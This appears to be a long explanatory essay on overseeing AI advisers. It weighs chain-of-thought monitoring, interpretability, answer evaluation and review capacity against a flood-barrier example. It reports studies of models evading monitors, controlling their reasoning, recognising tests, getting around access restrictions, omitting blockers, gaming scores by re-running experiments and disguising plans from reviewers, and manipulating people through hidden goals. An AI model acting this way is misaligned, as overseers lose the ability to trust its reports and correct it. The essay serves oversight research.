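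This is why *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* treats the design as a step towards hidden reasoning and considers the size of that step important. OpenAI has probably set the limit on looping low enough that Astra's depth is not much greater than that of existing models. The limit may offer less protection in designs that let later tokens read the hidden results of earlier loops, because a long calculation could continue from token to token without appearing in the text.

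If a model did all its reasoning this way, the city would have only the sixty-page answer and a very large set of numbers. UK AISI found that experts disagree about whether such designs will replace text-based reasoning. Redwood Research wants AI companies to regularly publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, so that buyers at least know which kind of adviser they have.

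### Control over the text

A chain of thought can also mislead a monitor if the model can shape it. Researchers call this ability controllability and measure it by asking a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuringly low scores, between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models. Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models scored higher, but scores fell when a model reasoned for longer, and further training reduced one small model's score by more than a factor of ten.

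OpenAI called the test a "canary eval" because it was meant to give early warning, and it did so six months later. Long reasoning is harder to control, so models should be compared on reasoning of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. UK AISI ran its own test and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

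Obeying an open instruction about lowercase letters is different from hiding a motive, and a model may have the ability without ever using it against anyone. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to in adversarial tests, mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning.

OpenAI does not know why control rose so sharply, and there are at least three candidate explanations:

- The recurrent design could be responsible. OpenAI is "quite confident" that it is not, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told critics that monitoring might become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", as Fortune (2026) reports.
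- OpenAI could have trained on the reasoning without meaning to, as Google did. The company is fairly confident that it applied no significant pressure of this kind.
- Control could be a by-product of needing the text less. OpenAI found that it rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning, and a model that does not rely on the text for its calculations loses little by rearranging it.

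The last of these fits the evidence best, but it rests on a correlation. It also has the worst implications, because monitoring would get harder as models get more capable, whatever their developers do about architecture or grading.

### Less to read, and better behaviour

Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests and found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's at most lengths. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes little or nothing. When Astra reasoned for longer, the gap largely closed in several tests.

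The gap did not close in a test much like the city's problem, in which researchers added a patient's own opinion to a prompt asking a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification for them. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol. An overseer who assumed that private reasoning is always franker than the answer would have checked Astra's reasoning when its answers were more revealing.

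OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it behaves better than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely to violate security and safety restrictions, and that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times.

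However, OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the fall from 73 to 34 could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. That can't be the only reason, because Astra also did better on tests of its actions. For example, when Astra encountered a warning or an access restriction, it tried to get around it in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol.

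It is hard to establish that Astra can be trusted with less monitoring without monitoring it, because it also showed more signs than Sol of recognising that it was being tested. These signs appeared in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks and 2.8% of Sol's. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags when those cases were excluded, but this excludes only cases in which a model put its suspicion into words. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra misbehaved very rarely but thought its results gave little evidence either way, partly for this reason.

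Some OpenAI staff were alarmed. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, wrote that reading the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses in monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not said what the limit is.

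The next release did not reverse the trend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests, and that in some tests its reasoning contained less for monitors to catch. The missing file is the more familiar worry for the city. If an adviser couldn't open the tide records and didn't say so, the engineers would get a confident answer that wasn't based on those records.

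### Necessary reasoning that leaves out the reason

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. Many researchers had hoped that such problems were confined to tasks a model can do without writing. They argued that reasoning the model needs can't be a justification made up afterwards, so it should show how the model reached its answer.

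They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records with 22 items each and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they deleted one item from a record, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without that item. Using Guan and colleagues' correction for hints, they calculated that the patient's sex must have influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses. For the item "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone), the figure was at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never gave either item as a reason for the diagnosis.

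The item might still have influenced the answer only at the very end, after the necessary reasoning was over. To test this, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without the item, stopped it where the model had settled on its answer, and then added the item. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine item. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning itself, by biasing a series of steps that were apparently about other things.

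Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity. The flood adviser could be at any of them:

| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | How the mayor's preference could enter | Does the reasoning reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The adviser settles on the barrier at once and then justifies it | Often not |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The adviser works out the costs, then lets the preference settle a close call | Not reliably |
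| 2 | Reaching the answer and processing the influence | The preference nudges many estimates slightly | Not reliably |
| 3 | A long run of steps mainly about the influence | The adviser has to plan how to please the mayor | Probably, if the run is long enough |

The "probably" in the last row marks the researchers' hypothesis. The hypothesis assumes that nobody has trained on the reasoning and that the model has little control over it. That is no longer a safe assumption for the strongest models. The hypothesis does fit earlier experiments in which monitors caught almost everything, since those tasks seem to have required long deliberation about what the monitor was looking for.

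The study's largest model has 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial system, and the influences tested were harmless. The method also measures a rate over many responses, so it cannot show whether the patient's sex affected any particular diagnosis. Even so, the result counts against relying on harder questions to make the adviser reason honestly.

### Looking inside the network

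If a system's text is unreliable, the overseer can examine its activations instead, though there are good reasons to doubt that this will ever give a reliable test for deception. The method is attractive because a deceptive system can write whatever its readers want to see, while faking its own internal computation seems much harder.

A network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and overlaps with others. Current interpretability tools recover only part of this structure, and it is hard to know how much they miss because nobody has a correct list of a model's thoughts to check them against. A convincing sign of deception would be strong evidence, but finding none is weak evidence against deception unless researchers understand nearly all of the network, and nobody knows whether 99% would be enough. A capable enough system might also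 learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool can't read it. Critics of chain-of-thought monitoring make the same complaints about written reasoning, and it would be inconsistent not to apply them to interpretability.

A monitoring tool can be worth using even if it is unreliable. Suppose the city thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser is deceiving it, and a probe with a 5% false alarm rate finds nothing. If the probe catches 90% of deceptive advisers, the chance falls to about 1.2%. If it catches only 30%, the chance falls to 7.6%. Both results are useful, but they would justify very different decisions, and the city can't tell which applies. Recall measured on models that researchers trained or told to deceive may not carry over to its adviser.

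Relying on internal evidence is safer when it suggests something that people can check by other means. If a probe indicates that the adviser represents its own estimate for the marsh as too low, the engineers can redo the estimate rather than trust the probe.

### Training for monitorability

If training can damage monitorability, it might also repair it. Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that makes its answer predictable:

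1. The model answers the same question several times, each time with its own reasoning.
2. For each answer, the developers calculate how likely the model would be to give it after its own reasoning, and how likely on average after all the samples of reasoning.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, adjusted for the length of the answer.

Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. If the reasoning made no difference, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be 0. The training focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which answer follows from a given text, which discourages it from inventing a private code. No monitor takes part in the training,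 so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one.

They tried this on models that earlier training had made hard to monitor. One was a coding model that cheated to pass the visible tests and hid the cheating. Another was a customer-support model that denied known product defects.

| | Coding model, before → after | Support model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| How often it misbehaves | 86.3% → 26.6% of programs | 55.6% → 24.5% of conversations about a defect |
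| Share of the misbehaviour that a monitor catches | 1.4% → 37.4% | 39.5% → 93.1% |
| Misbehaviour that gets through, per 100 cases | About 85 → 17 | About 34 → 2 |

Longer reasoning does not explain the gain. When the researchers simply rewarded the coding model for longer reasoning, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating. A third experiment used a model whose reasoning had been shortened to save money. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on difficult science questions and kept 80% of the savings, but it recovered only 24% on competition mathematics.

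These are the most encouraging results in this area, but it is unclear how far they extend. Anwar and colleagues have not shown that the gains persist after further training or under a determined attempt at evasion. They also distinguish three failures but target only one, in which the reasoning lacks the information a monitor needs. In another, the reasoning contains the information in a form nobody can read, and UK AISI did find Astra's style more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases of unclear meaning. In the third, the monitor misjudges clear text.

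Advice raises a further problem because the reward favours reasoning that predicts the answer. Ten pages in favour of the barrier predict "barrier" very well, whether or not the mayor's preference produced them.

### Losses that nobody measures

UK AISI interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Some are already visible, such as models recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. Others, such as a complete move to hidden reasoning, would be far more damaging but may never happen. The institute concludes that current methods mostly work on current systems but depend on properties that nobody designed to last.

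The pathways can reinforce one another. A model that needs less text gives the monitor less to read, and if it also recognises tests, its developers may not find out what they are missing. Many of the relevant properties are not measured, so a loss can go unnoticed. This appears to have happened already. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. If that is right, Gemini had this ability before Astra, but Astra was the first model whose developer measured it before release.

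### Which failures matter most for an adviser

OpenAI expects that a monitor that sees only an agent's actions would still catch many highly destructive ones. An adviser's overseer has no such fallback when the reasoning becomes less informative. The first failure to worry about is therefore influence that never appears in the text, because it requires no planning or ill will. Bürger and colleagues found such influence in the thyroid diagnoses, and OpenAI found it in the health questions.

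The worst case with an adversarial adviser is that it withholds work. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's actions alone rarely show whether a poor result was deliberate or the best the model could do. The chain of thought was supposed to settle that question, so an adviser's greater control over that text harms the city most in this case. Reasoning in hidden states would make the problem worse, but an adviser that can already leave its motives out of readable text does not need hidden states to conceal them.

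The city can pay for longer reasoning, which is generally easier to monitor and harder to control, but it may not be able to read that reasoning. In tests of Astra, UK AISI found that some long tasks were missing up to 80% of the reasoning summaries meant for users.

The city can also look for an influence without reading any reasoning, by comparing the adviser's answers to prompts with and without the sentence about the mayor. If the adviser chose the barrier in 75% of 200 answers with the sentence and 60% of 200 without it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The engineers would then know that the sentence was affecting the advice, even if the adviser denied it in every chain of thought. This method works for any influence that somebody thinks to remove from the prompt, but it would not reveal a preference that the adviser acquired in training, because that preference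 would be present in all 400 answers.

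## How evaluating answers fails when advisers are capable or adversarial

If the adviser's reasoning reveals too little, the city can judge the answer instead. It could ask for many recommendations, have its engineers rate them all, and keep the one they rate highest. But when the raters are fallible, adding more recommendations past a certain point makes the result worse.

### Picking the best-rated of many answers

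Suppose 30% of the adviser's drafts are sound, and the engineers give each of these 8 out of 10. Another 68% contain a flaw the engineers notice, and these get 4. The remaining 2% leave out a cost the engineers don't know about, and these get 9 because the omission makes the barrier look like a better bargain than it is. The city keeps the draft with the highest rating.

| Drafts requested | Winner is sound | Winner has a visible flaw | Winner has the hidden flaw |
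|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% |

The chance that the winner among N drafts is sound is 0.98ᴺ − 0.68ᴺ. Asking for more drafts helps at first because the winner is less likely to have visible flaws. After that, it mainly makes the city more likely to get the rare draft that its engineers overrate, even if the adviser is honest.

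*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) finds the same rise and fall whenever wrong answers score lower on average but their scores vary more, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. With enough samples, the top score almost always belongs to a wrong answer. The paper suggests using the pattern of scores to decide when to stop sampling. But this method assumes that the group of answers with the higher average score is correct, which the city may have no way to confirm.

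Choosing the option with the highest estimate also exaggerates how good that option is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) connects this to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated the item's value. If ten designs are equally good and their estimated benefits have random errors with a standard deviation of $10 million, the highest estimate will be about $15 million too high on average. With 100 designs, it will be about $25 million too high.

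A judge who only accepts or rejects drafts does not cause the same decline, but extra drafts soon stop helping. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the limit. If a share p of drafts is sound, and the judge accepts a share τ of the sound ones and f of the flawed ones, then a randomly chosen accepted draft is sound with probability

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

If 10% of an adviser's drafts on a hard question are sound, and a judge accepts 90% of the sound drafts and 20% of the flawed ones, only a third of the accepted drafts will be sound, however many the adviser writes. Adding judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

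Even random errors in checking can greatly reduce accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a test in which a small model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. With a perfect checker, the selected answer was right 77% of the time. When the researchers reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts, accuracy fell to 53%.

Training on people's ratings repeatedly applies the same kind of selection. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that such training raised human approval of a model's work while barely improving its correctness. In programming, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. But an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the study's code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After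 fixing the bugs in one of the experiments, the post found no evidence for the original claim. It still accepts that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, so the dispute is about how strong the effect is in practice.

One possible defence is a stricter judge. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models learned to exploit checkers biased towards acceptance, while checkers biased towards rejection only weakened the training signal. The experiments used small models and decisions governed by simple rules. A stricter judge would not help with the drafts in the table, because any standard high enough to exclude a 9 would also exclude every 8.

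### Re-running an experiment until it scores well

An AI that does research can also exploit selection deliberately. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as sycophancy and deception out of small language models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and submitted the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results on a leaderboard. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

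Some of the agents cheated. A monitor read the full record of every agent's work, including its chain of thought, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had re-run the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent made training data that copied the format of the tests, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that approved the code. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a re-run of a method that already worked well.

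When an agent re-runs a method and reports only the winning result, the re-runs are hard to detect from that result. The code works, the model is real, and the test did produce the score. The result is misleading only because it doesn't show how many attempts the agent made. The monitor found the re-runs because it could read what the agents had done and why. The 39 cases are only the ones it recognised, and Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

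Choosing the highest-scoring methods inflated the scores too, even without cheating. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, but each was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore retested the winning methods with an automated audit that had not been used to choose them, and the improvement held up for almost every fault.

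Another check was too weak to catch a side effect. It disqualified a method if the trained model had become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop of about ten percentage points could be within the noise. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten models scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times.

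### Ten sound studies and a wrong verdict

An adviser may also make mistakes that every reviewer misses, without cheating or choosing among drafts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about AI agents that do alignment research. They set aside agents that sabotage the work on purpose. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Before releasing a new AI system, its developer needs an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming.
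2. Nobody can safely measure this by giving the system a chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.
3. People's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so they will approve some wrong conclusions.
4. Agents that learn from this approval will make the kinds of mistakes that people approve.
5. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Here, a mistake could come to light only after the developer had released a dangerous system.

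Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but a developer that releases a scheming system may not get a chance to correct its mistake, and neither may the city with its barrier.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because they may be unfamiliar. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name.

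The overall verdict can be wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its new system is scheming. Ten papers each test the system and find no sign of scheming. Each test would miss a scheming system half the time and never flag an honest one. If the misses are independent, the probability that the system is scheming falls to 0.1%.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory fails for a scheming system, in which case all ten tests would miss it. The probability that the system is scheming is then about 17%, even though each paper reported its miss rate correctly. The city would make the same mistake if it counted ten simulations based on one storm model as ten independent reasons to build the barrier.

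This problem also limits debate and related methods, which mostly combine sub-answers as steps in an argument, not as uncertain evidence with shared causes of error. The developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then scoring the new studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to check, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

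The argument is persuasive about the mechanism but includes no estimate of how often it occurs. Bowkis and colleagues cite error figures for recent models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely claiming success in 29% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks, but these figures cover only errors that somebody caught. To study the errors people miss, they propose tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts cannot. Researchers could ask non-experts to evaluate the work, then use the experts' verdicts to count the errors the non-experts missed.

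### Talking the judge round

In conversation, an adviser can influence the person who judges its advice. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether a second AI system could protect people from this. They recruited 120 people to make four decisions, each after a conversation with an AI adviser:

- which of two candidates to hire
- how much access to their files to give a coding assistant
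- whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board
- which of three simulated funds to invest in.

In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or to choose a fund that paid the broker a high fee. Some participants had a "warden", a language model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden could not see the adviser's reasoning or block its messages, and was a weaker model than the adviser.

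People made the choice the adversarial adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The first figure overstates how many people the adviser persuaded, because some would have made that choice anyway, but the comparison between the two groups does not have this problem. The warden helped most with the investment (45 percentage points) and least with the hiring decision, where the 19-point difference was not statistically significant.

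The warden also made people distrust good advice. When the adviser was honest, participants with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. If following bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, then by these figures a warden is worth having only if at least one adviser in five is adversarial. The real threshold may be lower, because some of the apparent harm was minor. For example, people who refused the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to send it the files it needed.

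Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model played the person being persuaded. The warden reduced the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even wardens much weaker than the adversary cut it by an average of 21.2 percentage points. This suggests that recognising manipulation may take less ability than carrying it out. However, these adversaries had not trained against the wardens. An adviser that had might learn forms of persuasion that a warden would not detect, just as other models have learned to exploit the checkers that graded them.

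### A chess adviser that may want you to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to study advice from a system whose loyalty is unknown. A player faces an opponent of equal strength and receives advice from a far stronger chess program. The program's goal is either for the player to win or for her to lose. She knows the probability of each goal but not which one the program has. A hostile program is likely enough that she would do worse by always following the advice than by always ignoring it.

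Researchers would first train AI systems to play all the roles and then let people take the player's place. One result would be how likely the adviser must be to be friendly for the player to do better by listening to it. A threshold above 40% would be worse news for people who hope to use a superintelligent adviser than a threshold of 20%.

A hostile adviser cannot recommend obviously terrible moves, because the human player would stop listening. It has to suggest moves that look good to her but turn out badly several moves later. It might give good advice first to win her trust, but then she might reach a position strong enough to win without its help. A friendly adviser may have to recommend a weaker move that she can understand, because the best move can look bizarre to a person. It also cannot say anything that proves its loyalty, because a hostile adviser could say the same thing.

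Sometimes it makes sense to follow an adviser that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which. A player who guesses has a 10% chance of winning. If the adviser has a 20% chance of being friendly, following its advice doubles her chance. The same applies to a chess player who is about to lose anyway. The city's situation differs because its engineers know something about floods and a hostile recommendation could leave it worse off than no advice.

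Volunteers have played a version of this game called Deception Chess, but only twice. In each game, a player faced a chess computer with help from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. They all discussed the moves in a group chat, with a three-hour limit.

The first player won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had suggested mostly good moves early on to gain his confidence. One of them later kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad. That liar felt he couldn't drop the idea, because an honest adviser would not change his mind just because two liars disagreed. The honest adviser recommended a pawn move that he thought would win easily, but the player rejected it because it looked suspicious. Both the honest adviser and the liars had the difficulties that Miller and colleagues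 had predicted.

The second player was new to chess and lost. One of the liars urged him to capture a rook, while the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Short of time, the player took the rook and lost his queen. The honest adviser had struggled to explain his suggestions to someone who could follow only a move or two ahead, so he had little advantage over the liars in persuading him.

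The results fit the idea that deception gets easier as the gap in skill grows, but two games are too few to establish it. The second player also misunderstood some of the chess notation and did not realise that two of his advisers were lying. In other ways, the players had an easier task than the city, which has one adviser and will make one decision. The players always had an honest adviser to contradict the liars, and they could see within a few moves whether a suggestion had worked.

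### What the adviser doesn't say

Two advisers could produce the same sixty pages even though one has never thought of a fourth flood defence and the other has designed a better one and withheld it. An evaluator who sees only the pages must judge both advisers the same way. A more skilled evaluator would judge the pages better but still could not tell the advisers apart.

Omissions are difficult to find even when nobody is trying to hide them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. These results do not show how many false alarms the systems raised, so a person may have had to read many mistaken reports to find the 93 errors.

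Reviewers of a psychology paper know roughly what it should contain, such as the number of participants and how the researchers chose them. Engineers reviewing an AI adviser's recommendation to build a flood barrier have no such list. They can compare the barrier with every alternative they know of, but not with others the adviser could have proposed.

The city could ask other advisers for designs, or offer a prize for anything better than the barrier. If one of them proposes the fourth defence, the engineers can evaluate it like any other answer, but they still won't know whether the first adviser had thought of it. If nobody proposes it, they will learn nothing. Copies of the same adviser might all withhold it for the same reason. A prize gives an adviser a reason to reveal its best design only if it values the prize more than what it would gain by staying silent.

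### More work than people can follow

Even if people could judge any single answer, they might not have time to judge them all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI for signs that human review has failed to keep up. They compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the period up to June 2026.

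| | Change by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Code submitted by a typical regular contributor | Up 183% |
| Share of changes that another person reviewed, with no detected AI use | Still about 80% |
| The same share for accounts that submit changes in bulk | From about 50% to below 30% |
| Reviewers' comments per thousand lines, with no detected AI use | Down 54% |
| Reviewers' comments per thousand lines, with detected AI use | Down 64% from the overall 2024 rate |

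People therefore still review most ordinary changes, but they comment much less on each line. Comments per line fell roughly as much as they would if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say. Bulk accounts also lost less human review when the researchers followed a fixed group of projects, with a typical rate of 40%. Public projects may differ from the private work of the leading developers, although Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

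A proposed comprehension audit would test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Independent auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a system, study it, and then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. For perhaps ninety minutes, those people would have to explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and what they concluded from it. They could use an AI assistant to find and display material but not to answer questions. They would not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network that the field does not yet understand.

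If the group cannot explain an important part of the work, it fails the audit, and the company has to pause any release that depends on that work until somebody understands it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. The auditors can discover that a company is losing its understanding of its own research without examining every project. If 25% of its projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

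Nobody has tried these audits on a leading AI developer. They test only whether a researcher understands an argument, and she can explain it clearly without noticing that it contains an error. A persuasive adviser might even make a flawed argument easier to explain. The audits would still expose people who had approved work without understanding it. They would also delay correct work that nobody understands, and companies competing to release new systems may be unwilling to wait.

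A simpler test is already in use at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For its 2027 meeting, authors must submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the reason is that AI tools have made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. It limited each author to five papers, but its public list still shows 1,665 papers.

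STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare their slides but require a human author to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, though they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. That is far less time than checking the proofs would take, but a recorded talk is a weaker test than a comprehension audit, because an author could memorise an AI-written explanation and nobody could interrupt with a question.

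## Combining monitoring with evaluation

An overseer can use monitoring to decide which answers to evaluate most closely. Similarly, a programme committee without time to check every proof could watch the talks and then read most closely the papers whose authors explain them badly. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 100 of them bad, the monitor flagged 585, of which 90 were bad. Engineers who catch 90% of the bad answers they examine would find 81 of those 90. If they examined 585 answers chosen at random instead, they would find about five bad ones.

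Evaluation also improves monitoring, because nobody knows how much a monitor misses until somebody checks answers it has passed. This takes a lot of work when few of those answers are bad. In the example, the monitor passes 9,415 answers, ten of them bad, and a random sample of 500 has only about a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten.

### Will good behaviour carry over?

Monitoring is most useful where evaluation is least reliable. Carlsmith points out that people who judge a colleague's research usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to do it well. They may lack that reason with an AI system, in which case the work has to pass a stricter evaluation before they can be equally confident in it.

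Carlsmith treats evidence about a system as a question of generalisation: will it behave in areas where people can't check its answers as it did in areas where they could? For the flood adviser, the inference needs three premises:

1. The adviser gave good answers to questions the city could check, such as how other ports' defences performed.
2. Whatever made those answers good also operates when the adviser compares the barrier, the walls and the marsh.
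3. The adviser does not behave differently when it expects that nobody can check.

The track record supports only the first premise. To support the others, Carlsmith suggests experiments on how behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another, and tools that make a system's internals easier to understand. For example, researchers could train an adviser on easy engineering questions and test it on hard ones whose answers they have withheld. Carlsmith also considers training a system to imitate a trusted researcher, Bob, so closely that people would rely on it wherever they would rely on Bob. It is not yet known whether imitation carries over that far, but experiments could help settle the question.

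An adversarial adviser violates the third premise, but it can still have a good record. Suppose the city asks 200 questions about old defences and the adviser gets 190 right. An adviser that was right only 80% of the time would have less than a one in a million chance of doing this well, so the record is strong evidence of competence. But an equally competent adversary would also get 190 right, since it gains nothing by lying where the city can catch it. If the engineers thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the adviser was adversarial, they should still put the chance at 10% afterwards.

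The engineers can make the test harder to game by including questions that only look uncheckable. For example, they might know the result of an unpublished trial and ask the adviser to predict it. If an adversary slanted 5% of its answers to such questions, a set of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one slanted answer. This works only if the adviser can't recognise these questions as tests, and some recent models show signs of recognising tests. The adviser must also have something to gain by lying. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another of Carlsmith's essays, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if rogue behaviour could succeed there. The barrier recommendation may be a dangerous input if it would put the adviser's software in charge of the gates, but a quiz about old sea walls is not.

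Carlsmith concludes that when evidence about a system would be unreliable if the system were scheming, people have to compensate by evaluating its output. He would accept work from a system that might be scheming only temporarily, and only if people could check the work robustly, get the system to do its best, and block its other ways of doing harm. He is more hopeful about this approach for work that experiments or formal proofs can verify than for conceptual work.

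### When two checks are better than one

Suppose a monitor and an evaluator each miss 10% of bad answers, and the city rejects any answer that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of bad answers get past both. But if the evaluator misses 60% of the bad answers that got past the monitor, 6% get past both, and adding the evaluator helps much less than its 90% recall suggests.

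Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general rule. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses,

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% plus ρ times 9%. A joint miss rate of 6% therefore means a correlation of about 0.56. At a correlation of 1, the checks miss exactly the same answers, so the city gains nothing from having the second check.

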